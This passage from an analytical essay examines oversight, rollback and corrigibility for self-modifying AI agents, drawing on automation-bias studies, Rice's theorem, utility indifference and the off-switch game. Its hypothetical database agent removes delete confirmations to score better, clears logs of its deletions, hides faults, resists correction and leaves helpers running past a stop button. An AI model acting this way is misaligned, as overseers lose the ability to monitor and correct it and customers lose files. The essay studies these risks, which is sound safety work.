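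Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, people were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment he cites, by Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

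It is less clear that explanations solve this problem. Showing people which features of the input had mattered most improved their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman points out that these people also became no better at predicting the system, so the explanations had probably failed to explain anything. That is plausible, but his view is hard to test if he can discount every explanation that doesn't help. The better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the answer easier to check, and people then over-relied on the system less. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, there is no outcome-based objection to using it.

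### Explaining decisions instead of systems

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that people who demand explicable AI apply the requirement to the wrong thing. He thinks they want explanations so that a human can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decisions. But in his view, whether a decision needs an explanation depends on what it may do to people, regardless of who or what makes it. For example, he asks his daughter why she hit her brother but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts to dance, so he doesn't require children to be explicable in general.

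Robbins thinks an algorithm that classifies moles as possibly cancerous needs no explanation, because the consequence is only a biopsy and dermatologists struggle to put their own judgements into words. The algorithm performs worse on dark skin, but he treats this as a performance fault that explaining individual results would not fix. Refusing someone a loan does require a reason, so he would not leave that decision to an opaque system.

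The explanation must also be of the right kind. If a father asks his daughter why she hit her brother, "I raised my right arm and moved it forward" tells him how she did it, but he wants to know why, which is that her brother had taken her favourite toy. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new code likewise shows only how the system was modified. "The score went up" is also inadequate. It resembles the answer in Robbins's example, where a nurse asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and is told that it must have been right because the surgeon is the best in the world.

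He then argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. I think this is the weakest part of his argument, since recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones.

A reviewer who could not have written the agent can still see that "it slowed down the tests" is a bad reason to remove a safety question. Similarly, a lender may know that income and debt both matter without knowing how to weigh them.

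Robbins's proposal would save the engineer a lot of work because she would need reasons only for modifications that could hurt someone. She could approve a change to how the agent displays files based on its test results, but would need a justification for a change to how it deletes them. However, someone must first sort the modifications, which requires knowing what each one changes. Version 9's change to temporary files, for example, probably looked harmless. Robbins himself concedes that it is very hard to establish that an algorithm carries no risk of harm.

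### A track record that belongs to an earlier version

Old aspirin trials are still informative because tablets made this year contain the same drug. A self-modifying system doesn't stay the same, so by the time anyone has collected evidence that version 11 works well, the company may be running version 12.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a version fails in 1% of cases. The chance that it passes 300 independent, representative tests in a row is

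$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A run of 300 test cases without a failure is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After a modification, the count restarts at zero unless there is reason to think the modification didn't change the relevant behaviour. If the update process installs a new version every night and 300 realistic cases take a week to run, the company never has this evidence about the version it is using.

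Knowing what a modification changed can provide those grounds. If it changed only how the agent displays files, most of the earlier deletion tests probably still count, but some may not, because the parts of an agent interact. Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

Changes to a model's weights are harder to confine. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes how a neural network that trains on a new task can lose its ability to do an old one. Developers can prevent much of this loss by mixing old examples into the new training, as Erden acknowledges, so his claim that current methods "completely obliterate" existing knowledge is an overstatement. Still, a higher score on the new task doesn't show that the old ability survived, so someone has to test for it.

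People may also keep trusting a system after it has changed. In a study by Spatola that Buijsman discusses, participants solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they relied on it just as much after its accuracy dropped.

A defender of London's position could appeal to the track record of the process that produces the versions, instead of the record of each version. If the process has adopted 200 versions and none has lost a customer's data, that is some evidence that the next one won't either. But like the engineer's approval, this record loses its value once the system rewrites its modification mechanism.

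Control of a self-modifying system depends heavily on knowing what each modification changed, because otherwise an overseer can't tell which of her earlier evidence about the system still applies. She can often control it without understanding its internals, as long as she can retest it before it does anything important.

### Proof as a substitute

Unlike a test, a proof could cover every case, and nobody would need to understand a modification if they could trust the proof that it was safe. The Gödel machine takes this idea to its limit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose software includes a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is the machine's objective in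 mathematical form. A typical one is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state at the current time $t$, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime. $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over how the environment behaves.

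The machine modifies itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates candidate programs that would rewrite the software, along with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that running a candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is: $u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{do not rewrite now})$.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

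If the machine does not rewrite itself now, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The machine will not make a small improvement if waiting has a higher expected value. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites it does make globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

The proof also takes into account what the new version will do, including its own later rewrites. This addresses the problem of the expired track record, because the evidence for a modification also covers the versions that follow from it. People don't have to understand the new code, but they do have to understand the axioms and the utility function, because the proof is only as good as those inputs. If the utility function rewarded a database agent for completed tasks and left out the value of customers' files, the agent might correctly prove that it should stop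 asking before it deletes files.

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a computer can list, contains true statements it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. A real one would also miss improvements it couldn't prove in the time and memory available.

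Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests because of a more basic, practical obstacle. Whether a new search tool improves a coding agent depends on how the language model responds to the tool, and nobody has a set of axioms from which that response can be derived.

### What no general checker can decide

Instead of a proof of improvement, an overseer might ask only for a program that sorts harmful modifications from harmless ones. Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do, also limits what such a program can achieve. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever.

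Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't rule out checking a program's length or whether its text contains a certain line.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Their proof works by contradiction:

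1. Suppose there is an algorithm that always determines correctly whether running a program will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$.
4. The algorithm from step 1 would therefore reveal whether $T$ halts, for every $T$ and $I$. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so the algorithm from step 1 cannot exist.

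The 2016 preprint "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" concludes that containment is impossible in principle, because a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as input. The abstract of the 2021 journal version claims that "total containment" is impossible, which is closer to what the proof supports.

The conclusion depends on how they define containment. In the 2016 version, a machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. An overseer doesn't need to do both. Let $S$ be the set of safe modifications and $A$ the set that a checker admits. The proof rules out a checker that achieves $A = S$ for all programs. Safety requires only

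$$A \subseteq S,$$

which means that everything the checker admits is safe, even if it also turns away many safe modifications. Such checkers exist. One that rejects everything qualifies, though it is useless, and the practical task is to find one that admits enough to be worth having. In a similar spirit, CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, maintains that the argument does not preclude practical work on AI safety.

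Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can formally verify highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish how useful a restricted machine would be.

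Schmidhuber answers Rice's theorem differently, arguing that it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a limited number can still be far too large to check. Alfonseca and colleagues note that when they wrote, nobody had yet settled the behaviour of about 40 Turing machines (very simple abstract computers) with only five working states.

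### Admitting only what can be checked

A self-modifying system gives its overseer one advantage. She can refuse any modification that isn't in a form she can check, so she doesn't have to analyse whatever code the system happens to write. With the database agent, the company could require every command to delete a file to pass through a function that asks for confirmation. If the agent must write its scaffold in a restricted language, in which it cannot assemble new commands while running, an ordinary program can verify that each new version meets this requirement. The checker would reject some harmless modifications, and the agent would improve more slowly.

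This check would have stopped version 12. It would not show that the agent's questions are clear, or that the language model accurately describes a file when asking whether to delete it. Both depend on the model's behaviour, for which nobody has a comparable proof. The company could verify the confirmation rule but would still have to test the questions and descriptions.

### What people can read in current models

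An engineer can compare two versions of a scaffold and see what changed, if she has time to read them. A large language model is much harder to read. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training, and a list of the changed weights does not show her what the model will now do differently.

Researchers can read parts of these models by finding patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthening or suppressing a pattern to see how the output changes. Buijsman considers such work, which he credits the AI company Anthropic with pioneering, closer to real explanation than most earlier methods. But the parts of a network interact so much that a targeted change can have unintended effects, and he holds that nobody can yet properly explain what these systems do. Erden goes further and says that incomprehensible internals make AI uncontrollable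 "aside from its statistical guarantees". That exception is large, because most of the evidence psychiatrists have for lithium is also statistical.

Many models in 2026 also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can read this text, or have another program search it for signs of trouble, and it is often the quickest way to find out why an agent did something. If the database agent writes that it will skip the confirmation because the test is timed, the engineer learns something that the score would not have shown. But the text is not a complete record of how the model reached its decision, since a model can act on considerations it never writes down. An overseer can therefore treat a worrying passage as good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent has no problem.

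A modification can also make a system harder to understand. For example, an agent might work faster by shortening its written reasoning to abbreviations only it understands. It might still pass every test of its work, but its overseers would lose one of their few ways to learn why it acts as it does. They could decide in advance to reject such a modification even if it raises the agent's score.

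## Whether control requires the ability to stop and reverse it

No check catches every bad modification, so the company that runs the database agent also needs a way to stop the agent and go back to an earlier version. Even with a stop button and a copy of every past version, its engineer can prevent harm only if she notices the fault, she has time to decide what to do, a useful action is available, and that action works.

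### A stop button without control

A stop button alone doesn't give an operator control over the agent. If her screen counts every deleted file as a completed task, she has no reason to press the button when the agent deletes the wrong ones. If an alarm goes off but the deletion takes two seconds, she will be too late. Pressing the button might also shut down the customers' ordering systems and do more damage than the fault. If another program restarts the agent whenever it stops, pressing the button stops it for perhaps a minute.

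Definitions of meaningful human control often combine these parts. Boardman and Butcher, whom Liu and Xu cite, describe it as the capacity to influence the system by making informed choices in adequate time. Liu and Xu add that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion needs a way to change it, and the changed result must take effect.

An intervention succeeds only if every part does:

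$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{time}} \times p_{\text{action}} \times p_{\text{effect}}.$$

The probability that an intervention succeeds is the product of four factors, each the probability that one part succeeds given that the earlier parts did. If all four are 0.9, the intervention succeeds about 66% of the time. If the engineer notices only one fault in five, she will fail at least 80% of the time, even if the stop button always works.

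### Noticing the fault

People often miss errors in advice from a machine that is usually right, accepting its suggestion and disregarding information that contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment on this by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

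| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could reject any suggestion, but they mostly failed to notice when they needed to. The exact figures may not apply in a hospital, which would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

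People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results of a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned in *Trust or Verify*. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

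No group in that trial worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from not receiving three good recommendations rather than from believing three bad ones. Other evidence suggests that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

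Better design can help people judge a model's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, one group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9). The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. A company could similarly have other models flag suspicious code changes, as long as the self-modifying system can't rewrite those models.

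*Cognitive reshaping* also links automation bias to the difficulty of checking: people defer to the machine more readily when its answers are harder to confirm independently. This is a problem for anyone reviewing changes a system makes to its own code. A radiologist can see the whole mammogram, but a code change may do damage only when the system receives an unusual file months later. None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing an agent's modifications, though, so the size of the effect in that setting can't be inferred from the results.

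### Having enough time

Even a clear warning may come too late. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver reads or watches videos, and asks the driver to take over in situations it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

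One analysis in the review covered 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are also right-skewed, so some drivers need far longer than the average and won't have enough time if the car allows everyone only the average.

In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. A driver who was watching the road might have steered earlier, but one who relied on the warning had almost no chance of steering in time, even though the steering wheel worked.

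*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a finding by Sanghavi and colleagues that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds in a simulator experiment with 30 drivers and 18 scenarios. The gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect reaction time, but both affected how long drivers then took to control their own car. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* cites simulations suggesting that drivers need up to 40 seconds to regain a full picture of the situation, depending on what they were doing before.

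According to Liang and colleagues, longer warnings help only up to a point, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

An engineer at a desk can also react long before she understands the problem, although these numbers don't apply to her. She could press the stop button three seconds after an alarm and still need hours to find out which modification caused the fault and which version is safe to restore.

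### What control can prevent and what oversight can repair

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, terms often used interchangeably in AI regulation. They use "control" for technical and operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight includes policy, governance and review after the event, and serves to detect failures, repair their effects, or encourage people to avoid future ones. "Meaningful human control" is a broader term that can include both.

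Control in this sense requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each case. A car's fuel injection system works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers control it well because they can specify its limits completely. They can't do this for a system whose context keeps changing or whose range of actions is open-ended. Putting a person in the loop gives control over such a system only if she can understand each case and judge it quickly enough. Otherwise her approval is a formality and the process remains automatic.

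Oversight can succeed even when nobody is fast enough to prevent a failure. A bank, for example, can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment after it has gone through. But someone has to detect the failure, and the harm has to be something people can undo or at least reduce. Manheim and Homewood warn that detection can take a long time and that feedback sometimes masks errors. The database agent could mask its own errors if version 13 saved space by clearing the logs of what version 12 had deleted.

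As a rough measure of how well supervision works, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying its coverage, detection and remediation rates. If a company's procedures cover 90% of the relevant failures, detect 80% of those and repair 70% of what they detect, they deal with only about half:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50.$$

Manheim and Homewood argue that people can test the changes a language model makes to a complex system, or prove things about them, but that overseeing the changes in real time is "not meaningful" because even the system's developers often don't understand the effects. That seems right when an agent modifies itself every few minutes, but if it waits a week before adopting each modification, people have time to study it. Manheim and Homewood would presumably count such a review as a precaution before deployment, so they need not disagree.

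They acknowledge that their distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A quality inspector on an automated production line oversees the system if it consists only of the line, but if it includes her, she is part of how it controls its output. Rollback is similarly hard to classify. Restoring version 11 comes too late to save the customer records that version 12 deleted, but it stops version 12 from deleting more.

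Supervision can fail when a system's use changes, even if the safeguards stay the same. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. This safeguard no longer works if the passengers are children. A self-modifying agent can cause such a change itself. If version 20 starts several helper programs to work faster, a button that stops only the main program will leave the helpers running. The engineer has then lost the fourth part of her intervention, even though the agent hasn't resisted anyone, and she would find out only by testing the button again.

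### A button that nobody needed

Suppose that for a year the agent handled files just as the managers wanted, and that they would have approved every modification it made. Nobody tried to stop it. If anyone had, a fault in the hosting company's software, which the managers didn't know about, would have restarted it within a second. Was the agent under the managers' control that year?

This case follows a pattern that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to argue against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise but is just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

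In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses cases like this to distinguish guidance control from regulative control, which also requires the power to make things go differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the concept of guidance control for machines. Fischer imagines steering a car to the right without knowing that the steering is broken and would have taken the car right whatever he did. He still guides the car, and he drives just as he would in a normal right turn. John Locke similarly described a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Fischer concludes that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. On this view, the managers had the control that matters, because the agent's behaviour came from a process that responded to their reasons, and the hosting fault played no part in it.

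However, this answer depends on leaving the hosting fault out of the mechanism. Fischer holds fixed the mechanism that actually produced the action, which doesn't include Black, and asks how it would respond to other reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines and institutions as parts of the mechanism. If the hosting software is one of those parts, the mechanism fails the tracking condition, because the agent would have kept running even if the managers had had an excellent reason to stop it. People who agree that guidance is enough could still disagree about whether the managers had it.

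Others think control requires a present ability to intervene, and a later paper by Frankfurt gives a good example. A driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. In Frankfurt's view, the car still moves under the driver's guidance because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and is in a position to do so. The managers met only the first of these two conditions.

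Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that the two papers are incompatible. If acting requires this kind of guidance, Jones would not be acting once Black had taken over his brain, so the case would no longer show that he couldn't have avoided performing the action. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects more generally that nothing could cause a person to perform an action that they cannot avoid performing. Both objections are about whether Jones would still be acting. They don't affect the managers' case, because the hosting fault would only keep the agent running and would not make the managers do anything.

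*The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) explains how Alfred Mele turned the coasting example against Frankfurt. In Mele's version, a mind-reading demon would have paralysed the driver if he had decided to intervene. The driver never decided to, and Mele thinks he was still coasting purposively. Carter resists this conclusion by rejecting Frankfurt-style cases altogether, which will not persuade anyone who finds them convincing.

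Mele may well be right about the driver, but someone standing at the bottom of the hill still has good reason to care about the demon. Guidance seems enough to make the managers responsible for what the agent did that year, because they wanted it done and the hosting fault didn't affect it. But guidance doesn't protect customers next year, when the agent will probably have modified itself again and the managers may have to stop a version they have never seen. So if meaningful human control has to support safety as well as responsibility, it requires a working ability to intervene.

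People need not have this power at every moment. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, which discusses the principle that Frankfurt attacked, describes a driver who could have taken a different route but can't avoid a pedestrian who runs out in front of her. An earlier ability like hers can satisfy the principle. Similarly, the managers could have refused to launch the agent. This helps show that they are responsible for launching it, but it gives them no way to stop version 12.

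### How many modifications rest on a fault

While people work out what has gone wrong, the agent may go on modifying itself. If it adopts modifications at a steady rate $r$, and each version builds on the one before, the number that rest on a fault is

$$N = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{revert}}).$$

The clock starts when the process adopts the faulty version, which may be long before anyone suffers harm. At 2 modifications an hour, with 6 hours to detect the fault and another 2 to decide and revert,

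$$N = 2 \times (6 + 2) = 16.$$

Many of these 16 modifications may be useful on their own. But the process tested each one with the fault present, so some may work only because of it. The company can either discard all 16 or retest the ones it wants to keep on the restored version.

Detection takes up most of the time in this example, so halving detection time reduces $N$ to 10, whereas halving the time to decide and revert reduces it only to 14. If the company freezes all modification as soon as someone detects the fault, 12 modifications build up and nobody has to rush the decision. The ability to halt modification separately from the agent's ordinary work is therefore useful, though a dangerous fault calls for stopping both. Slowing the rate of modification helps even more, since only 2 modifications would build on the fault if the agent made one every four hours.

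Planning for the average case is as risky here as it is with drivers. If a fault takes three days to detect, the same agent will have made $2 \times (72 + 2) = 148$ modifications by the time the company reverts it. A company that kept only the last 100 versions would have none from before the fault to restore.

The formula assumes a single line of versions. In an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where new agents can descend from any earlier one, many agents may be free of the fault. To find them, people need a record of which agent descended from which.

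### What rollback restores

Rollback restores whatever the company stored, such as the scaffold, the model's weights and perhaps the agent's memory, along with the older version's faults. If the company restores version 11 but leaves the timed tests unchanged, the process may well produce something like version 12 again.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't undo what the modified version did. If the agent deleted a customer's records, the customer gets them back only if someone kept a separate copy, and if it emailed confidential files to the wrong person, that person still has them. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment because it keeps a record of the payment and can correct the accounts, which it can do without restoring an earlier version of its fraud-detection software.

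Copies of the agent also make a change harder to reverse. Manheim and Homewood point out that developers of open-weight chatbots, whose weights anyone can download, generally have no oversight of the systems other people deploy, and that users can bypass the built-in controls by training the model further. If version 12 has already reached customers' computers, restoring version 11 on the company's server does not change those copies. The engineer would have to know where they all are and have permission to replace them.

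The data that the faulty version produced may also outlast it. Suppose version 12 wrongly labelled thousands of files as redundant, and the company later uses those labels to train a new model. The new model may learn the same mistake even though nobody runs version 12 any more. To prevent this, the company needs to record which version produced each piece of data, so that it can discard the faulty labels before training. If it has already trained on them, it may have to restore the weights from before that training and lose everything useful the model has learned since.

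The company can make some effects reversible by delaying them. For example, the agent could move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them. If a fault took three days to detect, people could still recover the files, provided that the agent could not empty the holding area itself. Delay doesn't work for an urgent email, which has to go out at once and can't be taken back. For actions like that, the engineer needs a check before the agent acts, since even an instant rollback would come too late.

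## Whether a modified system can still be corrected

Restoring version 11 of the database agent also loses whatever version 12 did better. The engineer might prefer to keep version 12 and correct it, for example by teaching it that customers sometimes need files that look redundant. But the modification may have made the agent resist correction, perhaps by hiding its deletions or undoing her change afterwards. Or the agent may accept everything she tells it but no longer be able to generalize from it, so that it keeps the ten files she mentions but deletes a similar file she didn't mention.

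She could easily mistake one for the other, because in both cases the agent goes on deleting files after she corrects it. But an agent that resists correction needs different incentives, which would do nothing for an agent that can no longer learn.

### Conditions for corrigibility

A corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for such a system:

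- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Under the last condition, version 12 is not corrigible if it would write a version 13 that resists correction, even if version 12 itself cooperates. The condition about repairs would have helped the managers whose hosting software restarted the agent whenever it stopped, because a corrigible agent that discovered the fault would have told them.

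Unlike ordinary software, an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, according to a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, has an incentive to resist correction. If people replace $U$ with another function, the agent will stop pursuing $U$, and the future will probably score lower on $U$. Preventing the replacement therefore scores higher than allowing it, which is all that "incentive" means here. The agent needs no survival instinct, and the incentive remains even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different function. Language models don't work by explicitly maximising a utility function, so this argument is a reason to test them for resistance rather than a prediction that they will resist.

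Soares and colleagues doubt that penalizing deception would solve the problem, because the agent would still gain by influencing its programmers in some way that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this remedy to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button

They then studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. The designers want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

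The difficulty is deciding how much a shutdown should be worth. Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. The agent could reduce that chance to 10% by hiding a fault or raise it to 90% by misbehaving on purpose. Either would reduce the value of its work to 9. Its expected utility is then:

| Value of a shutdown | Work normally | Hide a fault | Misbehave on purpose |
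|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

If being shut down is worth too little to an agent, it does best by hiding its faults, and if it is worth too much, the agent does best by causing harm until someone shuts it down. When shutdown is worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing its work, it gains nothing by influencing the programmers' decision.

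Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an agent indifferent in this way. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat alone would not be enough, because the AI could take control of the detonator or the person. The general method compensates the agent for a press by adding a term $\theta$ to its utility after shutdown. If $U_N$ is the function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down, then

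$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a],$$

where $a$ ranges over the agent's possible actions. The compensation makes up the difference between the best result it can expect from working and the best it can expect from shutting down. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, the method is supposed to make the agent preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

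Utility indifference fails to make an agent keep its shutdown code because the compensation, $\theta$, is too generous. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 4, so $\theta$ is 6. If the agent deletes its shutdown code, pressing the button does nothing and is worth 0, but $\theta$ rises to 10. The total is 10 either way, so the agent loses nothing by deleting the code, and it gains if the deletion makes it slightly faster. The entry *utility indifference* on the forum LessWrong explains that such an agent behaves as if the shutdown function did not exist, so a self-modifying one will not keep it. Although an indifferent agent has no reason to fight the button, it has no reason to maintain it or build it into the next version either.

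Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements. Formal work published in 2026 still defines corrigibility by these five requirements. They are appealing partly because designers could aim for a system that stays open to correction without first writing down all of human morality.

### The off-switch game

An agent might have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with an agent that is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The agent tries to do as well as possible for the human but doesn't know $U$, which may be negative. It has three options:

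- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and presses the switch if $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Since this holds for every possible value of $U$, it also holds on average:

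$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options, so the agent never does worse by waiting. Suppose the database agent thinks a deletion has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the customer and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Deleting at once has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$. If the agent waits, the customer will stop a bad deletion, so the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$.

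The result depends heavily on the human's judgement. If the customer makes the wrong choice a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting is worth $8(1-e) - 6e = 8 - 14e$, which is better than 2 as long as $e$ is below about 43%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, deleting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.2e$, so waiting is better only if the customer is wrong less than about 3% of the time. Many of the doctors and radiologists in the automation bias experiments were wrong more often than that. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

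The original analysis of the off-switch game assumed that the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The agent's choice then depends on only five statistics.

The game also has no penalty for waiting, whereas the database agent lost points for every question it asked during its timed tests. In the game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

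The game's main limitation for self-modification is that the agent makes only one decision. Its incentive to wait comes from its uncertainty, and nothing in the game ensures that the next version will be equally uncertain. If a modification made the agent more confident without making it more accurate, it would defer less often, and its designers might not notice until it stopped waiting for them. They can't solve this by making every version as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain agent isn't very useful.

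Interruptions can also affect what an agent learns. If people stop the database agent whenever it opens a certain folder, it might learn to avoid the folder, or to open it when nobody is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise a result by Orseau and Armstrong, who treated an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. If there are limits on how often interruptions occur, some learning methods still arrive at the best behaviour for the agent's reward function. These "off-policy" methods can learn about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. The result does not show that the agent lacks a reason to disable the switch, and it depends on the learning method, which a self-modifying agent might replace.

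### Agents that foresee their own modifications

Whether an agent would make a harmful modification depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared agents that can change either their utility function or their policy, the rule by which they choose actions. Each agent maximises an expected sum of the form

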